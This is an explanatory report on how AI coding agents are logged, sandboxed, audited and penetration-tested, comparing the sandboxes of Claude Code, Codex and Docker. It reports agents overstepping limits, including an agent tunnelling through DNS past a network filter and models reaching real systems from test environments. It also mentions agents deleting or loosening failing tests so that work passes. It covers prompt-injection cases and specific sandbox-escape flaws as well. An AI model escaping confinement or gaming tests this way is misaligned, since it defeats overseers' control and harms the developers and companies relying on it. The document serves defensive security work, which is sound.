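# Logging, sandboxing, security audits and penetration testing of AI coding agents

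## What are the four practices, and what changes when the developer is an AI agent?

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by calling tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor and a browser. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Earlier coding tools suggested lines for a programmer to accept, while agents read a whole repository, run commands, install third-party packages and propose finished changes. They often have the same access to company systems as the developer who started them.

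Companies oversee AI coding agents with four practices from ordinary software security. They log what the agent does, run it inside a sandbox, bring in outside auditors, and hire or permit people to attack the system. Security teams developed all four for employees, intruders and conventional programs, well before language models could run commands.

### The four practices

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a common reference for the definitions. Practitioners usually call it SP 800-53. Each entry, or "control", is a short requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to do something.

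Logging means recording events so that someone can later find out what happened. NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence in a system. Each organisation chooses which types of event to record and must explain why that selection is adequate for investigating incidents. Every record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any person or thing involved. NIST does not expect organisations to record everything. For example, a system that can log every file access might do so only in particular circumstances, to limit the effect on performance.

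The controls also require organisations to protect logs from unauthorised change and deletion, and to review them for unusual activity at an interval they choose. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current text for the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use. In the most demanding of the programme's three classes, organisations must also hold "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed a given action, and a coding agent is such a process.

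A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The limits are set in advance and apply whatever the program attempts. The catalogue covers sandboxing under process isolation, which requires each running process to have its own execution domain, so that one process cannot alter another's code and the two communicate only through channels that the system's security functions control. NIST names sandboxing and virtualisation as ways to do this, and says their benefit is to limit what "potentially untrusted software" can reach.

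In an external audit, a party outside the company examines it against stated criteria or questions to establish whether its safeguards exist as claimed. NIST's "control assessments" are similar, although that control does not cover external audits, such as a regulator's. In a control assessment, an assessor determines how far the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Independent assessors must have no conflict of interest, must not assess their own work and must not act as managers or advocates for the organisation. They may come from another department of the same organisation, so an assessor can be independent in NIST's sense without being external.

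A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, to learn whether its safeguards hold under attack. A tester tries to get past a firewall rule, for example, whereas an auditor might confirm that the rule exists and matches the written policy. In the standard method in the NIST catalogue, testers start with full knowledge of the system, list its likely weaknesses and then try to exploit them. All parties agree the rules of engagement beforehand. The results always depend on the testers' time, resources and skill. NIST considers such tests especially important when an organisation moves from an older technology to a newer one, such as a new network protocol. Handing part of a programmer's work to a language model seems at least as large a change.

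The rule of least privilege also applies throughout. It means that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, and NIST applies it to "processes acting on behalf of users", so the rule already covers agents. The hard part is deciding what the task is. A developer's access fits a job that lasts for years and includes hundreds of tasks, while an agent may exist for ten minutes and need a small part of that access. On a strict reading, an agent that fixes one test should have less access than the developer who asked for the fix.

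NIST has not yet settled how the whole catalogue should apply to agents. It is drafting "overlays", which adapt the controls to particular kinds of AI system. The project took its current name in October 2026, and its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The outlet DHInsights classes coding assistants as single-agent systems. The annotated outline the project has released covers predictive AI, such as systems that screen résumés or score loans.

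### How a coding agent fixes a failing test

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program called the harness runs the tools (the paper's term is "runtime"). The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into an opening message and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may include a structured request to call a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness parses that request, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps. A session is one continuous run of this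 loop, from the first instruction to the last action.

Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to an operating system's kernel, which controls programs' access to resources, and the model to an untrusted user. A line in an instruction file that forbids the model to touch a production server is only guidance, and text that arrives later in the session can override it. The harness can enforce the rule with a check in its own code. Their experiments covered four general-purpose assistants in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine. They excluded coding agents because those run in more tightly controlled environments. The failures they found may therefore not apply to coding agents, although coding agents use the same loop.

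The loop also makes an agent easier to record than a person. The harness already handles the full list of messages, so saving a transcript of the session takes little extra work. Recording the content of an employee's whole session is a separate control. FedRAMP doesn't include it in any of its baselines, and an organisation that uses it must consult legal counsel.

Suppose a company publishes a billing library on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone can file an issue. A customer files an issue reporting that invoice totals round the wrong way, and one of the library's tests fails for the same reason. A developer starts an agent on a laptop and asks it to fix the failing test described in the issue. The job ends with a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the main code.

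| Step | Network | Credentials | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue and the code | Code host | None for a public repository, a token for a private one | None |
| Installs a package that the test needs | Package registry | Usually none | Local disk |
| Runs the tests | Often none | Sometimes, such as a test database's password | Temporary files |
| Edits files | None | None | Local copy of the repository |
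| Opens a pull request | Code host | A token that can push code | A branch of the shared repository |

The agent also has to call its model at every step. The model normally runs on another company's servers, so the agent needs a network connection and an API key.

Each of these needs also creates a route to harm, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box*, a preprint about Ghosh's own sandbox. The network connection used to download packages can also carry data out. An agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere. When the agent hands back its work, it can change files that nobody has reviewed, including those that control the automatic build and test jobs that run at the next push.

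Only the last row of the table needs a token that can push code. An agent on a developer's laptop may well have access to that token from the first row onwards, along with whatever else is on the disk. A working folder can contain environment files, private keys, login keys for other machines and cloud account credentials, all of which Ghosh's system refuses to copy into the sandbox. Fixing a rounding error requires none of them. Under least privilege, this agent would have access to only one folder, a few network addresses and a token for a single repository.

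### Two ways for the job to go wrong

An outsider may steer the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. The customer who filed the rounding issue could add a few lines telling the agent to do something unrelated. Such text can also appear in a project's documentation, a web page or the output of a tool. The harness adds it to the same list of messages that holds the developer's request, and the model has to work out from the wording which parts are instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their assistants mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way, and they consider this a breach of process isolation.

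*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect injection and separates it from direct injection, in which the person typing the request is the attacker. A developer with legitimate access has less reason to attack the company's own agent than a stranger who can file an issue. Indirect injection can also work without any action by the user. In EchoLeak, a 2025 case the paper describes, emails with engineered text could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out the recipient's sensitive data.

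The agent may also overstep its task with no attacker present. It could delete the failing test, loosen it until the wrong total passes, or look for a way around a blocked download. Ghosh cites a real case of an agent working around a network block, which OpenAI reported in September 2026. A research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, which the network filter did not cover. Chhabra and colleagues mention two more mundane causes, badly worded requests that accidentally override standing instructions and long sessions in which the accumulated text gradually shifts the agent's behaviour.

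Security teams know rough human equivalents of both. NIST says organisations should log the use of privileged functions because authorised users can misuse them, on purpose or by accident, and so can outsiders who have taken over an account. Prompt injection doesn't fully match either case, because the instruction comes from outside but the account is genuine and the developer started the process.

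The reason an agent oversteps matters more for some practices than for others. Ghosh designs the sandbox assuming that everything inside it is hostile, so it does not matter why an agent tries to open a forbidden connection. The reason matters more in a penetration test, which NIST describes as an attempt to duplicate the actions of adversaries, because testers have no adversary to imitate when an agent oversteps unprompted.

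### How an agent differs from a human developer

Speed is the most obvious difference. An agent can issue its next command as soon as the last one finishes, at any hour. Ghosh's demonstration run produced 102 signed records, 46 of them decisions on whether to allow an action. The records leave out anything the agent did inside the sandbox without crossing its boundary. If an organisation reviews its logs weekly, an interval chosen with employees in mind, an agent's session could begin and end days before anyone looks.

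One developer can also start ten agents in a morning, all running the same model and sharing its weaknesses, so text that misleads one may mislead the others. Chhabra and colleagues add that an injected instruction can spread between agents that exchange messages.

An agent often works under the identity of the developer whose login and tokens it uses. A log can then contain the required name for every event without distinguishing the developer's actions from the agent's. An organisation can meet the control on irrefutable evidence with proof about an individual or a process acting for one, so, read literally, the control could be satisfied without establishing which of the two made a change. Chhabra and colleagues list agents with excessive privileges and agents whose identity someone has spoofed among the serious risks to organisations.

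An agent can also be misled by instructions in the data it reads. People fall for deceptive messages too, and NIST asks organisations to train staff to notice warning signs such as an unexpected email or odd grammar. But a developer who found strange instructions in a bug report would normally know that a customer wrote them and that customers don't assign the work. An agent receives both the bug report and its assignment as text through the same channel.

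Finally, an agent has no career to damage and no legal liability of its own. The NIST catalogue relies partly on deterrence. For example, before users log on to a US government system, they must see a notice that the system may monitor them and that unauthorised use carries criminal and civil penalties. NIST requires this notice only when human users log on through a human interface. That limit is reasonable, since any penalty for what an agent does has to fall on the people and companies that run it.

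## How does a sandbox confine a coding agent?

Installing a package in the failing-test job involves most of a sandbox's limits at once, because the agent has to start a program, read files, write to the disk and connect to a server outside the company. Anthropic documents Claude Code's sandbox in enough detail to trace that command from the model's request to the finished download.

### One command, from request to download

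When the model generates a command to run the project's package manager, the harness first checks the command against its permission rules, which can allow it, refuse it or require the developer's approval. At this point the harness has only the text of the command. In one permission mode, a second model also checks whether the command is safe. If the sandbox is on, Claude Code normally approves the command without asking anyone, since the operating system will confine whatever it does.

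The command then starts inside the sandbox, and the operating system takes over the checking. It lets the package manager write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but almost nowhere else. It also blocks direct network access. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a separate view of the machine's connections that here contains no route to the outside. On macOS, the system blocks all connections except one. In both cases, traffic can leave only through a proxy, a small program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to pass on approved traffic.

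The package manager requests a connection to the package registry through the proxy. The proxy checks the registry's hostname against an allowlist, which contains the only destinations it permits. The list starts empty, so Claude Code pauses the command and prompts the developer for approval. If the developer approves, the proxy allows the registry for the rest of the session. The proxy then looks up the hostname's addresses and refuses the connection if all of them are local, such as the developer's own machine. The registry has a non-local address, so the proxy allows the connection and the package downloads into the project folder.

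Some packages run their own scripts during installation. Nobody approved those scripts and no permission rule checked them, because their text was not part of the command, but they still run inside the sandbox. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, David Wiesen explains that the operating system launches each of the OpenAI agent's commands with reduced permissions, which every process the command starts inherits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* uses this inheritance as its main argument for operating-system limits. A harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor it once another process takes over, and attackers often reach a blocked tool through a permitted one.

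Without that support, Wiesen's first prototype for Windows used environment variables, settings that programs read when they start, to point network tools at a dead address. Most ordinary tools used that address and failed to connect. But any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, as many harmless programs do. The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from that account. Claude Code also uses environment variables to direct programs to its proxy, but on Linux and macOS a program that ignores them can't connect at all, even to a permitted host, because the proxy is the only route out.

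### Why file limits and network limits need each other

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, an agent's file access and network access must both be limited. Suppose the customer's issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the developer's login keys. If the sandbox limits only files, the agent can still send out anything it can read, which must include at least the project.

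If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent can't send the keys anywhere directly, but it can edit a file that another program will later load outside the sandbox, such as the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. It can also edit Claude Code's own settings, which include the allowlist. Anthropic warns customers about this if they switch off file isolation but keep the network rules. The same danger exists inside the project folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely, so the sandbox also protects certain files there.

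### Confinement on the developer's own machine

The lightest design runs the agent's commands on the developer's machine and has the operating system restrict them. Claude Code and Codex both offer this. On macOS they use Seatbelt, a built-in feature that enforces a written policy on each process. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. By default, Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's requests to the kernel. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which connect to other programs on the same machine, including those outside the sandbox.

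OpenAI's Codex sandbox deliberately shares almost everything with the host, including the kernel, the installed compilers and libraries, and the files. Many developers change their laptops' set-up on a whim, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, so reproducing that environment in a container can take work, and some tasks depend on tools that run on the host. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the developer's actual project and tools. Windows Sandbox is also unavailable on the Home edition of Windows.

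On a Mac, the sandbox needs no extra software. Linux users install bubblewrap, plus a relay program for Claude Code, and recent versions of Ubuntu may need an extra security profile. Set-up is harder on Windows, where Claude Code has a sandbox only if it runs inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, and OpenAI's sandbox needs administrator rights to set up. Anthropic claims that its sandbox design avoids the overhead of starting and managing a container.

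This design stops a command from writing outside the project or contacting an unapproved network host. It protects less against kernel attacks, because the command and the host machine share a kernel.

### Containers

A container is an isolated process environment that shares the host's kernel but has its own files. A company prepares an image with the tools a project needs, and the developer mounts the project folder into the container. The agent can't reach other files on the laptop unless someone mounts them too. This can stop the agent from reading login keys in the developer's home folder, which the lighter design lets it read by default.

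The whole harness can also run inside the container. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and its file-editing tools and add-ons run outside the sandbox under permission rules. Anthropic says a session with all permission prompts turned off should always run in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox that wraps the entire program.

Most of the work in setting up a container is building the image, keeping it current and deciding which network destinations to allow. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish an example container with a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations. One sandbox may also fail to run inside another. For example, Codex's Linux sandbox needs kernel functions that a container's configuration may block. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to rely on the container and switch off Codex's own restrictions.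 OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the Codex login, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also uses containers, and it runs each job in two phases. During set-up, the container can use the network to install the packages the project needs, and it has access to any secrets the customer has configured. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default. In the rounding bug example, the package would be installed before the model read the customer's issue.

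### MicroVMs

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, which gives each agent its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, separates the microVM from the host. Docker relies on this boundary, so the agent can have administrator rights inside the microVM. Each microVM also has its own copy of Docker's container engine. Agents often need containers to run tests, and an agent with access to the host's engine would have full access to the developer's environment.

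How much the agent shares with the host depends mainly on how the developer gives it the project. With a direct mount, the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. In clone mode, the microVM has read-only access to the original repository, and the agent works on a private copy. Its changes reach the host when the developer fetches them. Clone mode protects the original from changes, but the agent can still read any passwords stored in the project folder.

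*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) argues for a separate kernel on architectural grounds. The agent never touches the host's kernel, so an attacker would have to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in microVMs for this reason. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't call Seatbelt weaker, because that comparison depends on which attacks one expects.

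SideKernel is Prasakis's own microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs, and the paper is mainly about convenience. Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, 33 of whom used or had once used some form of isolation for coding agents. Eight of the 33 had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Prasakis didn't time any of the products, so these answers are the paper's only evidence on speed. They can't show how much a microVM in particular affects speed, since some respondents used full virtual machines, operating-system confinement or a separate computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

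Prasakis then ran 23 yes-or-no tests on five microVM sandboxes, checking for built-in ways to do ordinary things such as keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's score is weak evidence, because Prasakis designed both the product and the tests around the same complaints. Docker's equal score is more informative, although a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how easy a feature is to use. A Linux microVM can't run native Mac applications, so it can't be used to test them.

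| Design | Shared with the host | Set-up and speed | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system confinement | Kernel, tools and most files | Little to install, nothing extra to start | Writes outside the project, unapproved connections |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | An image to build and maintain | Also reads of unmounted files, if a firewall covers the network |
| MicroVM | Mounted folders and a few forwarded services | Tools, logins, ports and file sharing to arrange; few complaints of slowness | Also direct attacks on the host's kernel |

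The harness can run outside the sandbox that confines its commands. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents three prototypes that send every command to a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the developer allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses a virtual machine. All three follow the same protocols and work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi, so a developer could change the type of isolation without changing the agent.

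### What the products do by default

Few developers change every setting, so the defaults matter a great deal. The table lists the defaults as of late 2026. For Claude Code, it shows the limits that apply once someone turns on the sandbox.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On from the start? | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode | Yes, for any agent launched through it |
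| Can read | Almost the whole computer | Almost anything the user can read | The mounted project and the microVM's own disk |
| Can write | Project folder, a temporary folder, folders the developer adds | Project folder and temporary folders | The mounted project and the microVM's own disk |
| Configuration files in the project | Protects agent and editor settings, shell start-up files, Git hooks and Git configuration | Protects the whole Git folder and two folders of agent settings | Writable with a direct mount, protected in clone mode |
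| Network | Empty allowlist, with a decision on each new host | Off | Allowlist with a default set of hosts |

Git hooks, which appear in the table's fourth row, are scripts that run automatically when a developer commits or pushes code. An agent that could edit a hook could run code outside the sandbox the next time the developer commits. To protect hooks, Codex makes the whole Git folder read-only. Committing writes to that folder, so the agent should need approval to commit. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file, so the agent can commit inside the sandbox.

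Claude Code's defaults are more permissive in two other ways. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside with approval, and the permission mode determines who or what gives that approval. Administrators can turn off both behaviours for a whole company.

Codex is stricter by default. OpenAI applies the sandbox automatically and recommends read-only access in folders without version control. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles, one of which lets users remove the restrictions. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes. Its managed network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

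Both companies let the agent read far more than the project, which least privilege would forbid. OpenAI allows this because compilers and build tools rely on libraries and configuration files elsewhere on the machine, and limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI accepts that the agent may therefore be able to read files containing API keys. It blocks the network partly so that a command that reads a key can't upload it. The block also stops the agent from downloading packages without further permission.

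Blocking network access does not fully protect the files an agent can read. Even in a sandbox, anything the agent reads into the session goes to the company that runs the model. Once the developer allows some network access, the safety of the readable files also depends on which hosts are permitted.

The sandbox also saves developers time. Anthropic reports that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The company argues that constant prompts lead people to approve requests without reading them, so fewer prompts could also improve safety. The figure is hard to generalise from because Anthropic doesn't say how many developers it covers or how it counted the prompts. It also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

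### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds a secret key to approved requests, so the agent never holds the key. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent sends a request to its model provider without a key. A proxy on the host intercepts the request, adds the key and forwards it.

Claude Code can do something similar for other services if the developer configures it. Commands in the sandbox get a placeholder instead of the key. When a command sends a request to a permitted host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt traffic that it would otherwise forward still encrypted. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy must also sign them again with the real key.

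A credential proxy prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still use it. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to every request for GitHub, a misled agent can do anything there that the token permits. The same limit applies to how Docker handles login keys for other machines. The private keys stay on the host, but by default any process in the microVM can ask the host to authenticate with them.

Claude Code's cloud version limits what the agent can do with a GitHub token, as well as the risk that the token is stolen. When the agent is ready to open its pull request, it contacts a Git proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy checks the request, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for this job, and then attaches the real GitHub token. In the rounding example, the agent could push its fix only to that branch, which is close to least privilege.

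### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The limits described so far apply to each action separately. Reading a customer file and sending a web request may each be fine, but sending the request after reading the file could leak data. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services, takes the order of events into account. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* reports that it is a preview and runs only on Macs with Apple chips.

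Strands Box uses Seatbelt to block every way out of the sandbox except through four checkpoints. Two run the agent's shell commands and Python code, a third handles connections to outside tools, and the fourth handles network traffic and replaces placeholders with real keys. A policy engine checks each action at these checkpoints and blocks any that no rule permits. All four checkpoints write to a single event history, so a rule can connect actions that went through different tools. For example, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read from a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

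Other rules set conditions or quotas. Marc Brooker of AWS suggests allowing an agent to push code only after the tests pass, or capping its payments at $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack three times in ten minutes. If it tries a fourth time, it gets a refusal that names the rule, so it can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

The rule about tests would suit the failing-test job, but an agent could also satisfy it by deleting the failing test. A better rule would refuse the push if the agent had changed the test files. This would work only if those changes went through the checkpoints. If the developer gives the agent direct access to a folder, reads and writes there don't enter the history.

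Brooker admits that the rules can be hard to read and write, and he suggests having a coding agent draft them. A company that does this would want a person to check the draft, since the rules are there to restrain such agents. The interpreters and checkpoints also add a lot of code, and he acknowledges that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. A plain operating-system sandbox has less code to trust but can't express a rule about the order of actions.

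### How the defaults compare with NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, has published a list of controls for coding agents. NVIDIA considers three of them mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the project folder.
- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the project.

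NVIDIA wants configuration files to be editable only by hand, with no option for the user to approve an agent's change. Its reasons are that hooks and add-ons often run outside the sandbox, and that a poisoned configuration file in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies it.

Companies should also block reads outside the project, put the whole development environment in the sandbox, give the sandbox its own kernel, and inject secrets as credential proxies do. They should require fresh approval for every exception, and renew or clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't build up in them.

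For shell commands, Codex and Claude Code (with its sandbox on) broadly satisfy NVIDIA's mandatory rules, although each protects its own set of configuration files. Neither blocks reads outside the project by default. Docker Sandboxes provides a separate kernel, hides the rest of the laptop's disk and injects the model provider's key, three measures that NVIDIA recommends but doesn't require. However, with a direct mount it breaks a mandatory rule by leaving Git hooks and agent settings writable, a problem that clone mode fixes.

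NVIDIA's advice on approvals is stricter than what Claude Code does. NVIDIA says it is inadequate to approve an action once and then let it run many times, but approving a host once in Claude Code opens it for the rest of the session. Claude Code's automatic mode is closer to the advice in that it opens hosts for one command at a time, but a classifier model normally gives the approval, whereas NVIDIA asks for a person to do it.

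NVIDIA bases the list on its red team's experience and doesn't report how many attacks each control stopped, but the mandatory items match the reasoning above about files and networks. The recommendation on reads is harder to follow in practice, for the reasons OpenAI gives.

### How this compares with a human developer

In Prasakis's survey, 26 of the 68 coding agent users were running their agents in an isolated environment. Another 35 had never done so, and most of those had never considered it. The true number of confined agents may be somewhat higher, since seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. But a third of the agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects a smaller share of developers in general to isolate their agents.

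When the sandbox is on, it restricts the agent more tightly than most companies would restrict a person. Few employers make developers ask before contacting each new website or stop them from changing their own editor's settings. Developers would find such limits hard to work under, because their work changes from hour to hour and the company can't list in advance everything they will need. Wiesen rejected one of Windows' built-in sandboxes for Codex for the same reason, since it suits programs whose access needs are known in advance.

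In Claude Code, a command that the developer types usually runs outside the sandbox, even in the same window where the agent's commands run inside it. The developer's command has the same access the developer has in any other terminal. For example, when the agent installs a package, the package's scripts can reach only the hosts someone has approved, but when the developer types the same command, the scripts can usually reach everything the developer can.

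## What does a sandbox leave uncovered?

A sandbox can only confine an agent while it is running, and some products carry on working when it isn't.

### When the sandbox is off and nobody notices

GitLab, a code-hosting company, offers coding agents that work on a runner, a machine that carries out a project's automated jobs. The agents run inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. If that program is missing from the container image, or the machine doesn't give it the privileges it needs, the agent runs without it. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the job log then shows a warning, but the network rules don't apply, so the agent can reach any destination the runner can.

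Security engineers call this failing open, because the work continues without the safeguard, whereas failing closed would stop it. Claude Code's sandbox also fails open by default. GitLab lets administrators make jobs fail if the sandbox can't start. Projects can't switch this requirement off, but GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation everywhere. It checks for the sandbox program by name, and a project that uses its own image or set-up script can give that name to a different program. GitLab therefore also suggests a firewall on the runner's host, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

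Enforcing a sandbox can also stop legitimate work. In June 2026, GitLab's agents failed to start in projects that used the default configuration with the sandbox on. GitLab's incident record, *2026-06-03* (2026), attributes the failure to a configuration change and a sandbox proxy that couldn't handle one type of connection. The quickest fix for such an outage is to turn the sandbox off, but someone then has to remember to turn it back on.

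A sandbox can also stop enforcing one rule while the rest of it works and the user's settings stay the same. Docker Sandboxes blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, so that programs inside can't use it to send data out. Docker applied the block when it first created a sandbox's network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. After a restart, programs in the sandbox could send ICMP traffic to any host, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

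In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from third-party cybersecurity test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic blamed weak separation between the test environments and production systems, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026).

### What an approved service or key can reach

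An allowlist limits which hosts an agent can contact, but not what it does there. GitLab's list of recommended hosts for software development, which is off by default, contains more than 100 domains, including package registries, code hosts and every storage bucket at one of Amazon's S3 addresses. If a developer turns the list on so that the agent in the failing-test job can install one package, the agent could also upload the billing library to a stranger's bucket. GitLab warns that data could leave through these hosts.

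An approved service can also have flaws. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a vulnerable package proxy on the allowlist, according to Docker's *17,600 Actions*. Docker Sandboxes also once had the DNS gap that let an OpenAI agent in training past its network filter, an incident OpenAI reported in September 2026. A program inside the sandbox could bypass the allowlist by hiding data in DNS lookups for an attacker's domain, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039*.

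Some of these services run on the developer's own machine. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach the local control socket of Docker's container engine and have Docker do things the sandbox forbade.

The credential proxy in Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that could send a key to a domain the developer had not approved. The flaw involved third-party kits, which package an agent with its tools and settings. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the AI service, not where the key was going.

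An update to the kit could therefore replace the destination with an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report on the flaw, adds that the policy log showed only a permitted connection. An administrator reading the log couldn't tell that the proxy had sent a key.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw, which affected 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Docker had closed a related gap on 3 November, when its proxy stopped inserting a developer's custom secrets unless the developer had listed the hosts that could receive them, according to its release notes (Docker, 2026).

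Keys are easier to steal once they are inside the sandbox. In Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a helper for installing packages didn't check package names properly, so a crafted name could run a command inside the sandbox. Researchers at BeyondTrust used this to read temporary credentials for the sandbox's own account role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the attack didn't escape the microVM, but what an attacker could do next would depend on the permissions the customer had given that role. BeyondTrust also bypassed Amazon's first fix. Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, had a simpler flaw. Its login credential sat in a process's memory, and the default set-up gave administrator rights to anyone with a shell. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) states that such a person could impersonate the account that had started the sandbox.

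### Output that runs somewhere else

Coding agents are meant to produce files that other programs will run, usually outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues report seven weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of the seven, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it.

In one of the Cursor findings, the agent could replace the Python program in a virtual environment, a folder inside the project that holds the project's own copy of Python. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, started the replacement when it looked for Python installations. Other findings involved similar use of editor tasks and hooks. The agent stayed within its limits, so a monitor that watched only the agent would have had no forbidden action to report.

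This research comes from Pillar Security, which sells a product that tracks such handovers and so has a commercial reason to stress them. The vendors' responses are therefore useful evidence. Cursor fixed its flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity bug in Codex. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them because it considered them difficult to exploit.

Copying files between a sandbox and its host can put the host at risk. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* warns of a flaw in the commands that copy files to and from a container, including the copy command in Docker Sandboxes. A malicious container could use the flaw to create or overwrite files anywhere on the host.

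A vendor can protect hooks and editor settings, or run the programs that read them inside the sandbox, but it can't protect the project's source code from the agent, because the agent's job is to change that code. Suppose the hidden instruction in the customer's issue asks the agent to fix the rounding error and also to add a line that copies each invoice to an outside address. The sandbox would allow the change because it is an ordinary edit to a project file. The line would do harm only when the billing library ran in production, with production's network access. NVIDIA excludes this risk from its list of sandbox controls and treats manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

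### When the check and the action refer to different things

In Docker's credential flaw, the developer approved a service, and the key went to a destination. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many published attacks on coding agents to mismatches of this kind. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and a later step connects that name to a different object. The paper describes five places where this happens:

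- A harmless-looking file name can be a symbolic link, a file that points to another one, such as a list of passwords.
- A command that normally only reads can have options that make it write files or run programs.
- Git can follow configuration that it finds in a folder, including instructions to run a program.
- An editor may recognise a virtual environment by its contents, so a rule about the folder's name misses it.
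- A person can approve a request, and the agent can then change the file that the request refers to.

GitLab's search for a sandbox program by name is open to the same problem.

Commey's remedy, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), bases its decision on the object a request refers to and then checks that it uses that same object. The agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox in which it can't read the project, open a network connection or start another program. The agent can only send signed requests to a broker, a separate program outside the cell. The broker checks who sent the request, works out which object it refers to, and applies the policy to that object, asking a person if the policy requires it. It then carries out the request and records the result.

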